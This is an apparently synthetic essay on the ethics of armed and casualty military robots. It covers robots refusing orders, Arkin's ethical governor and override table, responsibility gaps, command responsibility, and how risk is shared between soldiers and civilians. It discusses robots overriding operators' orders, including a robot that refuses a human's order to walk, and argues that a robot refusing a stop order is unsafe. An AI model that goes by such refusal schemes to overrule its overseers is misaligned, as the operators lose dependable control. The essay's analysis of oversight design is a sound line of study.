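The table supports letting a robot refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop. Military law has long treated defiance of an order to stop as especially serious. The US Army's Lieber Code of 1863 allowed a superior to kill on the spot a soldier who was committing a violent crime and disobeyed an order to stop.

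One argument against the distinction between refusing to fire and refusing to stop is that holding fire isn't always safe. If only the robot's fire is keeping a gunman from shooting, a wrong refusal to fire can kill as many people as a wrong refusal to stop. An enemy could also exploit a switch that shuts the robot off, as Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) warn in *Robots in War*. An order to stop could even be wicked, for example if a sergeant wanted gunmen to finish killing villagers whom the robot was protecting.

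These cases justify protecting the stop command with codes so that only the patrol can send it, but they don't justify letting the robot overrule it. A robot that could reject an immoral order to stop could also misread the scene and reject a proper one, leaving the soldiers with no dependable way to stop it from firing.

The robot also needs limits on what it can do without an order. Refusing to fire on one house should not free it to choose another target. The casualty robot can reasonably drive to a wounded soldier without an order, because people can usually reverse a bad movement.

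### Five checks on an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a mechanism for rejecting spoken instructions into a robot's control software. It covers five conditions:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** it can do it now.
4. **Social role:** its role obliges it to do what this speaker wants.
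5. **Permissibility:** doing it would violate no norm.

On the patrol, an order to fire fails the check on capacity if the robot's magazine is empty. An order from an enemy with a stolen radio fails the check on role, and an order to shoot a prisoner fails the last check. The sergeant needs to know which check failed to decide whether to reload the gun or withdraw the order.

The rule for the last two checks is

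obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

Agent α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and has no permission to omit it. In standard deontic logic the second condition follows from the first, but here the obligation comes from the speaker's rank and the permission to omit comes from safety, so an agent may not adopt a valid order as a goal if safety permits it to omit the action.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated refusal and override with a small humanoid robot on a raised surface. The robot sat and stood when told to, but refused to walk forward because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it refused again because walking was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and it walked. The promise created an exception to the safety rule, but the robot did not check whether anyone was in a position to catch it. In combat, a sergeant's remark that a house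 is empty should not override what a robot's camera shows.

The safety rule would also need rewriting for an armed robot. It counts an action as unsafe if it might harm anyone, so a robot following it would never fire at a person. The designers would have to replace "harm" with "unlawful harm", which brings back all the difficulties of recognition and proportionality.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) lists which refusals a user may override. Users may override a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. They may also override a refusal based on law or ethics after a structured dialogue, if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. This is reasonable for an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital. But the rules conflict when an armed robot refuses to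 fire on children, because the order is both illegal and dangerous to bystanders. The ban on overriding must take precedence, because a war crime does not become lawful when a commander accepts liability for it.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor in Arkin's design requires people to accept responsibility before a mission and whenever they override the ethical governor. In the prototype, operators enter their name, military number and date of last training, and a server checks them. They choose a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays each obligation to use lethal force in plain language, one at a time, and the operator must acknowledge every one. The full design calls for explanations of how the system establishes military necessity, identifies targets and judges a proportionate response.

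After each obligation, the advisor shows related cases from the news and the relevant laws of war. Next, it lists any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

During the mission, the operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
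| Do not fire | No | Locked |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| May fire | No | Can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Locked |

One person can lock the weapon without explanation, like pressing an emergency stop. Unlocking it takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, each sending a separate coded message. The operator first reads an explanation of every rule the shot would violate and ticks each one off. The system logs the override and notifies higher authorities at once. If the override concerns the law of war, the notice also goes to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities.

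Arkin and colleagues do not generally recommend unlocking and say it may be wise to leave it out. They allow for it because of Walzer's argument that leaders facing an imminent catastrophe may have to break the rules and bear the guilt. An ordinary firefight endangers a patrol but is not the kind of catastrophe Walzer described, so the patrol's robot does not need this exception.

The override in the table is also unsafe because it always reverses the governor's decision. An operator might use it to lock the gun while the governor permits firing. If a child then appears and the governor withdraws permission while the override is still on, the second row applies and the gun can fire. A safe version needs a separate stop command that always locks the gun.

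Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype with an experimenter posing as an inexperienced user. One scenario came from a video in which a helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb, wounding one. The pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor correctly displayed the duties towards prisoners. The test did not measure whether such warnings change what operators do, and people who click through the same screens before every mission may stop reading them.

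### When the machines disagree

Before refusing an order, a robot may have to reconcile conflicting reports. Bringsjord and colleagues designed an adjudicator for this, a program that weighs reports from other machines and gives people a recommendation. In their example, a NATO squad is considering whether to destroy a former hospital that may contain terrorists, civilians or nobody. The adjudicator must assess whether the good effects of destroying the building would sufficiently outweigh the harm, as the doctrine of double effect requires.

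It grades its belief in a claim from 1 to 4. At level 1, at least one other agent believes the claim. At level 2, believing it is more reasonable than suspending judgement, and at level 3, more reasonable than believing the opposite. At level 4, every agent believes it. The belief that the strike would *fail* the requirement changes as reports arrive:

| New report | Level |
|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody, so a strike would achieve nothing | 3 |
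| A faulty low-altitude drone contradicts itself | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| The repaired low-altitude drone sees that they are civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator therefore does not approve the strike. It handles a contradiction that would make an ordinary prover useless, and the repaired drone's report replaces the faulty one.

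The final verdict still counts the high-altitude drone's opposition to the strike, even though that drone was wrong about the building being empty. The two drones oppose the strike for incompatible reasons. Without the discredited report, one machine would support the strike and one would oppose it. Bringsjord and colleagues want the adjudicator to weigh the arguments behind each claim. But the four levels depend on which agents believe a claim, and roughly on how many do, so three cameras with the same fault could outweigh one good camera.

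They also answer an objection based on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. They reply that their machines submit claims with supporting arguments instead of rankings, but they accept that the adjudicator is close to a dictator, though they prefer the term "philosopher king". The adjudicator's near-dictatorial power is a good reason to keep its output a recommendation. They had implemented only part of the reasoning and assumed that the sensors' findings had already been converted into logical statements.

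### Children in the house

Shots come from an upstairs window and pin down a private in the lane. The sergeant orders the armed robot to fire on the house. The robot's camera and thermal imager show three children through a ground-floor window.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar case and ask whether to defer to the robot, which may have more information, or to the officer, whose order seems legitimate. Much of the conflict disappears if the robot passes on what it has detected. The sergeant was returning fire and did not know about the children, so the order was not manifestly unlawful. The robot should decline to fire into the ground floor, send the image, and offer to fire only at the upstairs window, if its bullets would pass above the children.

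How a robot phrases a refusal matters, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) sets out a way to compare styles of response. A supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy, and the robot complies, refuses and expresses concern, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for trust, safety and blame. On the patrol, the most useful part of a refusal is the offer of an alternative, because the private still needs covering fire.

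If the sergeant now repeats the order to fire on the whole house, the sergeant does so knowing that there are children on the ground floor and that the gunman is upstairs. Firing into the children's room would be manifestly unlawful, and no combination of keys should unlock the gun for it.

### When the robot is wrong

Suppose instead that the three figures are gunmen crouching behind a low sill, and the software mistakes them for children because only their heads and shoulders are visible. The robot refuses, the gunmen keep firing, and the private is hit.

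The other soldiers still have their rifles, so the robot's refusal does not disarm the patrol. The operator can also look at the image and see three men with weapons. The operator then needs to correct the robot's factual error ("these are children"), not its rule ("do not fire on children"). A good design would let people correct the error quickly but never cancel the rule.

A dishonest sergeant could abuse this by calling children gunmen, so the robot should save the image along with the correction and the names of those who made it. The operator and the sergeant are both in the lane, so they could turn Arkin's two keys. But they aren't very independent, because the sergeant gave the order and the operator is a subordinate under the same fire.

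Whether corrections help depends on how well soldiers can tell the robot's mistaken refusals from its sound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot refuses to fire 100 times because of children and is right 80 times. If soldiers correct 15 of the 20 mistakes but also reverse 8 of the 80 sound refusals, the robot's gun supports the patrol in 15 more fights but endangers children in 8 others. An army should measure how often soldiers make both kinds of reversal in training before it allows corrections in the field.

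The robot could also make the opposite mistake and miss children who are there. It would then have no reason to refuse, and the sergeant might give an unlawful order because of its report. Walker-Munro (2023), in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that soldiers must be able to take reasonable steps to check a machine's information before anyone gives an order. The article discusses an Australian War College scenario in which machine assessments lead to an unlawful order for a pilot to attack. The pilot's duty to disobey is hard to apply there because the data that would reveal the crime are wrong. On the patrol, having a soldier look directly at the window is a better check than looking at the robot's screen again.

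### The robot as a witness

The robot's cameras also record the patrol. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily. A robot could report what soldiers conceal out of loyalty, and its presence might deter some crimes.

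Lin and colleagues worry that this would damage trust within a squad. Soldiers who know a camera is running may hesitate to back each other up, even when doing so is lawful, because they do not know all the facts and fear how it will look later. Refusals could also affect discipline more widely. If robots are allowed to refuse orders, soldiers may come to think they can refuse more orders too, "for better or worse".

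Loyalty that depends on hiding crimes does not deserve protection, but the worry about hesitation is reasonable. It applies more strongly to a robot that makes accusations than to one that keeps records. Software that sends an alert whenever it detects an "assault" would sometimes report a soldier for dragging a wounded villager out of the line of fire. A sealed recording that investigators open only after a complaint avoids this, and it can also clear a falsely accused soldier.

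The patrol must not control the seal on the record, or soldiers with something to hide could erase the evidence. A copy could go to military lawyers outside the unit, much as Arkin's design notifies them of overrides. The patrol could still park the robot around a corner before doing something it wanted to hide, so the record should also show when someone moved the robot away or covered its cameras, and who gave the order.

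## Responsibility for what the robot does

A sealed recording can show who gave an order, what the robot's software detected and when its gun fired, but it cannot settle who is responsible if the robot killed a civilian. Some philosophers fear that nobody is responsible for a death when software chose the target. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later used it to argue against autonomous weapons.

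### Causal, moral, criminal and command responsibility

People are causally responsible for a death if something they did or failed to do contributed to it. Their state of mind is irrelevant, so a robot or a falling roof tile can also be causally responsible.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) explains the usual view that people are morally responsible only for what they had some control over and could have foreseen. They may be answerable for an outcome, meaning they owe others an explanation and perhaps an apology, without being blameworthy. For example, a sergeant who takes a reasonable risk that ends badly is answerable for the outcome but has done nothing wrong.

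Criminal responsibility requires an act that the law forbids and, usually, a particular state of mind. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) says that war crimes generally require a person to have acted purposely or knowingly. A soldier who shoots a farmer he honestly believes is a fighter has therefore usually not committed a war crime.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them, even if they did not order or want those crimes. At the International Criminal Court, a military commander who should have known about a crime can be liable even without actually knowing about it.

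### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

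1. To fight a war justly, a side must use means that allow people to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, above all those of civilians.
2. It is unfair to hold programmers responsible for decisions of the weapon that they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible for them, for the same reason.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
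5. There is no one else to hold responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow limited this argument to machines that choose for reasons of their own and learn from experience. He thought they would fall between tools and full moral agents, as child soldiers do. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. The patrol's robot is close to artillery if people fix its rules before each mission, and less like it if the software keeps learning in the field. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the whole argument, arguing that it presupposes an incoherent idea of an autonomous weapon.

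### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appeal to respect. He argues that if nobody takes responsibility for killing enemies, we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they can't identify anyone to prosecute. Sparrow allows for accidents and condemns only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

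The premise is plausible if "responsible" means answerable, but too strong if it means blameworthy, because many deaths in wars fought entirely by people would not satisfy it either. A careful rifleman who kills a farmer he mistook for a fighter may not be to blame, and perhaps no one else is either.

Himmelreich doubts that responsibility gaps are wrong in themselves. He defines a gap as a case in which an agent that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something for which nobody is responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be. He points out that this definition also covers animals. A bear that kills a hiker leaves a gap, yet few people would call that an injustice. Unlike the bear, however, the robot is there because an army chose to send it, so it is reasonable to expect the army to answer for that choice.

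Even a real responsibility gap would have to be weighed against other harms. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that a commander may also be guilty for refusing to use AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

### Programmers who could not predict the result

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing programmers who were not negligent. First, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took on the responsibility. Second, if the weapon learns, its later decisions may reflect its experience more than its original program. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

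Scharf and Bazzy reply that developers influence who dies without going near a battlefield. They choose the training data and the thresholds at which software labels someone a target, and those choices can be reckless. Sparrow can accept this, since he never excused negligence. The disagreement is over cases where a careful team builds a system that still behaves in ways the team didn't expect. How many such cases there are depends on testing, because a mistake that a competent test would have revealed was predictable.

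### What a commander controls

Himmelreich's main reply concerns the commander. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which they gave the order, and
- it would occur in none of those in which they did not.

Suppose the sergeant orders the armed robot to guard an orchard and engage fighters. Whether it shoots one particular man depends on details such as the light and what he is carrying, so the sergeant does not control whether that man is killed. But the sergeant does control whether the robot might shoot anyone there. Himmelreich calls this possibility a probabilistic outcome and argues that controlling it is enough to meet the control condition for responsibility.

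In one of his examples, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies but is plainly responsible. Since the killer intends harm and a commander may not, another of his examples is a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers on a risky mission to save a climber. The climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted everyone to survive but must still answer for the decision to take the risk.

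This argument shows that Sparrow was too quick to excuse commanders, but it has limits. It makes the sergeant responsible for taking a risk, not for the farmer's death itself. On this account, two sergeants who take the same risk are equally responsible even if only one of their robots kills someone, which many people find hard to accept. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a neighbourhood where almost every driver rolls through a stop sign and one of them injures a child. It seems unreasonable to blame all the drivers for the injury, though they were equally negligent.

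Himmelreich also limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about using the weapon. If headquarters orders the sergeant to keep autonomous firing enabled, headquarters bears more of the responsibility.

Wood reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the robot to a trained dog, whose handler is clearly responsible for what it does.

Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The person's consent answers part of Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to hold officers responsible. But consent does not make the volunteer guilty of anything, so it would still be odd to punish that person for an unforeseeable killing. The proposal makes better sense as a way to guarantee that someone explains, apologises and has the power to withdraw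 the robots.

### Sharing responsibility and sanctioning machines

Sparrow considers one candidate for responsibility at a time, while others divide responsibility among several people. St Amant and colleagues trace it to those who plan and carry out operations, those who build and verify the robot, and those who design the procedures and training for using it. Scharf and Bazzy add procurement officers. Dividing responsibility defeats Sparrow's argument when several people each made a small, avoidable mistake. If all of them took proper care, it does not make any of them blameworthy.

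The robot itself might also bear some of the responsibility. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, treats responsibility as something people assign to others in varying degrees. He expects them to assign more of it to robots with more "autonomous power", meaning the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous but has little autonomous power, because it can only explode when triggered. A robot that tracks people, learns and chooses among responses has much more. Autonomous power may predict how much people will blame a robot, but people can blame something that does not deserve it. Hellström also suggests that designers may need to control unwanted tendencies to hold robots responsible.

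Sparrow argues for a stricter standard, under which a machine is punished only if it suffers in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, so sending it to be destroyed in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of using robots. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots against this kind of objection.

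Punishing software is also difficult because it is unclear which robot to punish. St Amant and colleagues imagine investigators who find an exact copy of the robot they want, or the same vehicle with newer software. In practice, an army would correct every copy, including those that had never hurt anyone.

When US courts convict a corporation, fine it or suspend its licence, the penalty affects the people who manage and own it, as Spadaro (2023) observes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Companies are therefore a weaker precedent for punishing a robot than they seem. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon would serve any purpose of punishment. That goes slightly too far, because deactivating a faulty robot does stop it from killing again, but an army should take that safety measure whether or not anyone is to blame. If the army also stopped paying the maker until the fault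 was fixed, the penalty would affect people who could respond to it.

### Command responsibility and a subordinate that commits no crime

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three elements of command responsibility in the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. The accused must have been the superior of those who committed the crimes. The accused must have known of the crimes or been in a position where the law treats them as knowing. The accused must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes.

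To be a superior in this sense, a person needs effective control, which the court defines as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or report them to the authorities. Evidence of this control includes the power to issue orders and to replace or discipline people.

If the patrol's operator deliberately aims the robot's gun at villagers and the sergeant looks on, the doctrine of command responsibility clearly applies, because the operator is a subordinate who commits a crime. The doctrine fits badly if the robot's own software picks the villagers as targets. Spadaro gives three reasons. First, in law, the relationship between superior and subordinate is one between people, which is different from control over a weapon. Second, a superior's liability derives from a subordinate's crime, and a robot cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Third, a superior has a duty to punish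 the subordinate, and a machine cannot be punished.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, hold that a commander can be liable for a machine's forbidden act even though the machine lacks intent. According to Spadaro, they reason that a commander can also be liable when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine always lacks intent.

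Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that the system is properly designed and tested, monitor it and intervene, while any discipline would apply to the humans involved. The aim is sensible, but under the Rome Statute judges must construe crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy, so legislators are better placed than courts to make this change.

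Knowledge would also be hard to prove. Justice in Conflict points out that commanders often lack the technical expertise to understand these systems. Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable targeting defects can still be liable. A law against reckless deployment would hold such a commander liable more directly, without treating the weapon as a soldier.

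### The farmer and the software update

Suppose the armed robot receives a software update the night before the patrol. The new version detects more fighters behind cover and, according to the test report, mistakes 1 civilian in 1,000 for a fighter. The sergeant reads this figure, switches on autonomous firing and gives the robot a lawful order to engage armed fighters coming out of the orchard. A farmer walks out with a hoe on his shoulder, and the robot kills him.

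Investigators then find that the software made two mistakes in tests on 2,000 civilians, which is indeed an error rate of 1 in 1,000. But both mistakes were among the 100 civilians carrying long tools, so the error rate for that group was 1 in 50.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training images showed few farm tools | Added images or warned the army |
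| Tester | Both mistakes involved long tools | Reported the rate for people with tools |
| Sergeant | The overall rate, and that people farm here | Asked what the tests covered, or left autonomous firing off |
| Operator | The software had marked a fighter, four seconds before firing | Checked the image and pressed stop |

St Amant and colleagues offer two tests of accountability. A person is accountable if they could plausibly have foreseen the moral implications of the robot's behaviour and could have considered alternatives that avoided a bad result. They apply these tests to a driverless supply truck that hits a pedestrian in an Iraqi town. If the truck's sensors fail in an unpredictable dust storm, nobody is accountable for the failure. If the sensors fail in normal conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable, and so are the designers if they did not tell the commander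 about the sensors' limits.

By these tests, the tester bears the most responsibility for the farmer's death, because one more line in the report would have changed the sergeant's decision. Suppose the robot meets 40 villagers that day, 10 of them with long tools, and fires whenever it makes a mistake. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of killing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

At 1 in 50 for the ten with tools, and treating the risk to the others as negligible, it is

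1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The sergeant knowingly accepted a 4 per cent risk and has to justify that. The sergeant did not have the information that would have revealed most of the actual risk. But a sergeant in a farming village had reason to ask about tools, so not knowing is not a complete excuse. The developer shares responsibility if they knew that the shortage of images mattered and kept quiet.

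The operator is the easiest person to blame but had the least opportunity to prevent the death. They had only four seconds to overrule software that is usually right. Mako notes that Israeli operators in Gaza reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds approving each AI-generated target. Even if the operator had typed their name into Arkin's responsibility advisor that morning, they still would not have known about the hoes.

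The update also weakens Wood's answer, because an officer sent the new version to the front without giving the sergeant and the operator time to learn how it behaved. The investigation should include that officer, who is not listed in the table.

Prosecutors may be unable to convict any of these people. None of them meant to kill a civilian, so a war crime is hard to prove, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which is missing here. A negligent tester might face punishment under national law or military discipline. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. That could cover a tester who hid the result, but not one who overlooked it. The family could seek compensation from the state, but Mako warns that state immunity and classified evidence often block such claims.

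The case is harder if none of the people involved makes a mistake. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 1,000 for everyone, the tester reports it properly, and the robot still kills the farmer. The sergeant faced a 4 per cent chance of this. But if the army sends out 100 such patrols, the people who approved the robot should expect about four deaths, with a 98 per cent chance of at least one.

They are therefore the right people to answer for it. A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) argues that unpredictable weapons in general may leave a legal gap but not a moral one, because the politicians and commanders in charge knew or should have known that the weapons were unpredictable. In the farmer's case, they would have to explain why the benefit to soldiers justified about four civilian deaths per 100 patrols. If they have a good explanation, no one is to blame, but they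 will still have answered to the family.

### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that people blame machines more readily than philosophers do. Hellström cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions about radiation treatment and job applicants. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided on a step by itself than when it asked a person to confirm it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports that participants in another experiment blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous one almost as much as the human working with it.

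*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a more recent experiment, also varied who gave the orders. Participants rated both a human and an AI system in a story about making money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the human told the AI to do the hacking, and in another the AI told the human. When the one carrying out the task had a medium degree of agency, participants gave it more of the blame, whether it was the human or the AI. If this carries over to war, a sergeant who gives a robot a general order may escape some of the blame for what it does, even though the sergeant chose to give it that freedom.

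People sometimes blame a machine's developer for what it does. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested how more than 520 participants reacted to a medical AI system, and reports that they blamed the developer more when the patient died. Whether the system could explain itself made no detectable difference to their attitudes towards it (F(2,523) = 0.82, p = .443). An army should therefore not expect a robot's explanations to change how a bereaved family feels about the robot, though investigators would still need those explanations.

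These participants were judging cases about hospitals, deliveries and bank fraud, and soldiers may react differently. Spadaro cites a study in which military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. This is concerning if it leads them to blame the weapon.

A court cannot convict the robot, so the blame may move to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign a share to the AI system and when they can't. The paper relates the problem to what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes an excessive share of the responsibility. On the patrol, that operator would be the soldier who had four seconds to press the stop button.

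## Protecting soldiers, civilians and the wounded

The farmer in the last example died because a robot fired. A robot can also let someone die by failing to act, so an army that uses robots to protect people has to decide when inaction is wrong.

A protective decision is one meant to keep somebody from being killed or hurt. On the patrol, it could take any of these forms:

- shielding, such as parking the armed robot between a wounded private and a gunman
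- defence of others, which means using force against someone who is attacking a third person
- interception, which means destroying a projectile before it arrives
- rescue, which means reaching people in danger and carrying them away
- triage, which means choosing whom to treat or carry first when there is not enough help for everyone.

### Duties to act

To protect soldiers, civilians and the wounded, a robot needs obligations, such as "if a soldier is wounded and the robot can reach him, it ought to go to him". Prohibitions alone cannot make it protect them, and neither can a filter such as Arkin's ethical governor.

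Duties to act are harder to write than prohibitions. A robot can usually obey all its prohibitions at once by stopping, but duties to act can conflict, as when there are two casualties and one medical kit. A ban on firing at the clinic also stays the same at all times, while a duty to rescue needs a trigger, a limit on the harm it may cause or risk, a rank among the robot's other duties and a point at which it ends. Without the limit, the casualty robot might drive through a family's wall to reach a soldier, and without the end point, it might keep going back under fire for a man who has died.

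The Geneva Conventions require each side to search for and collect the wounded, including the enemy's, and to treat some before others only for urgent medical reasons. A casualty robot programmed to rescue only its own patrol would therefore carry out only part of its army's duty.

Defence of others matters most as a justification for force when the attacker is not already a lawful target. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who is threatening nobody. But if a villager whose brother died yesterday runs at a private with a spade, he is probably not taking part in the war, so only the danger to the private can justify using force against him. The force must stop when the danger ends and be no greater than the private's safety requires. A soldier nearby might have to shoot the villager, but an armed robot could drive between the two men and take the blow.

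A robot has no life to defend, so it cannot claim self-defence. Rules of engagement that let it "return fire when attacked", as a soldier's might, allow it to kill to save equipment. The rule should instead let it return fire to protect people whom the attack endangers.

### Whose soldiers and whose civilians

Protecting one person often means moving the danger to someone else. The best-known dispute about this followed Israel's 2008–2009 war in Gaza. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin had written about military ethics in fighting terrorism, and the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer accused them of putting the safety of "our" soldiers above that of "their" civilians. *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) quotes a passage in which Margalit and Walzer say this priority erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

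In an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that view. They said a state's duties depend on whether it has "effective control" of a territory. Where it does, it is responsible for everyone there, citizen or not, and must act like a police force. Elsewhere, its army must try to reduce harm to civilians, and they pointed to the leaflets, warning shots and more than 150,000 phone calls Israel had used to warn people in Gaza. But if some civilians are still close to the fighting after such efforts, they argued, the state has no justification for endangering its troops to spare them.

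Kasher and Yadlin (2016) gave the reasons in more detail in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state owes each soldier a compelling reason for every risk it imposes. They imagine two armies that obey the law of war equally well, one of which treats its own soldiers as cannon fodder. If we judged the armies only by how they treat the enemy's side, we would have to call them morally equal, which Kasher and Yadlin find absurd. They also place the first responsibility for civilian deaths on fighters who hide among civilians, and ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a fighter's neighbour who chose not to leave.

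Margalit and Walzer replied that many people who stay have little choice because they are old or sick, are looking after a relative, or have nowhere to go. An army that takes their safety seriously has to find out whether they are still there, which is dangerous. They also pointed out that an attacking army almost by definition does not control the ground it is attacking. They accepted that a state may take special risks to *rescue* its own citizens, as Israel did in its 1976 raid on Entebbe airport. But they argued that civilians' citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers impose danger on them.

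In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, Walzer (2016) added a point that seems to me decisive against a policy of accepting no extra risk.

Kasher and Yadlin accept the principle of proportionality, which sometimes rules out the attack that is safest for the soldiers and so already requires them to take more risk. Walzer holds that if a soldier asks why he is in danger, the state can answer that one reason is to avoid the deaths of innocent people.

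Walzer's own standard is that soldiers must accept "some risk", and he says philosophers cannot be more precise. An officer can work with that, but programming a robot requires a number. The "as-if" thesis, which *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* criticises, is more definite. It tells a commander to accept only as much harm to foreign civilians as he would if they were citizens of his own state. Kasher and Yadlin object that this would forbid all collateral damage in war, because a state tolerates none when it deals with criminals at home. That does not follow, because armies defending their own towns do accept some danger to their own citizens.

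### Letting a machine take the risk

A robot can sometimes take a risk that would otherwise fall on a soldier or a civilian. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that this creates a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to potentially lethal danger if a safer means would work as well. The principle applies only if other things are equal and the safer means would not be unjust or make the world worse.

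Because of those conditions, Strawser's principle does not require anyone to send the robot on the patrol if it would save soldiers by killing more villagers. Galliott, in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, responds to Strawser on a different issue, the worry that something is wrong with a fight in which only one side can be killed. That worry has less force in the village, where the eight soldiers walking beside the robot can also be killed.

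Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also treat risk as central. They argue that armed autonomous robots are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. Reducing total deaths is not enough in their view, because a robot could do that while moving most of the danger onto people who had no say in it.

Arkin has long argued that robots could make civilians safer too. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is reaching for a gun may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait until the man has fired, because it risks only equipment. This argument works only when the robot is the one in danger. If the man is aiming at a nearby soldier, waiting could get that soldier killed.

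### The robot goes in first

The patrol reaches a room that may hold a gunman, and a family may be in there with him. The sergeant has called out and nobody has answered. Soldiers could go in first, or the armed robot could go in with its autonomous firing switched on. The robot takes the first bullet, but it identifies people less well in the dark and its machine gun is a clumsy weapon in a small room. With invented figures, the expected deaths are:

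| Who enters first | Soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Robot, free to fire | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On average, sending the robot prevents 0.18 soldier deaths and causes 0.10 additional civilian deaths. Someone who wants only to minimise total deaths would send it, but someone who counts a civilian's death as more than 1.8 times as bad as a soldier's would not. Under Simpson and Müller's test, sending the robot needs to be justified because it triples the family's danger.

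Kasher and Yadlin's answer depends on who controls the village. If the army does not yet control it, the warning has been given and their view favours sparing the soldiers, within the limits of proportionality. If the army does control it, they would require police methods and no collateral damage, which rules out the robot as programmed. Control is often unclear. Here, the enemy left yesterday and the patrol is now searching house by house, so an officer could argue either way.

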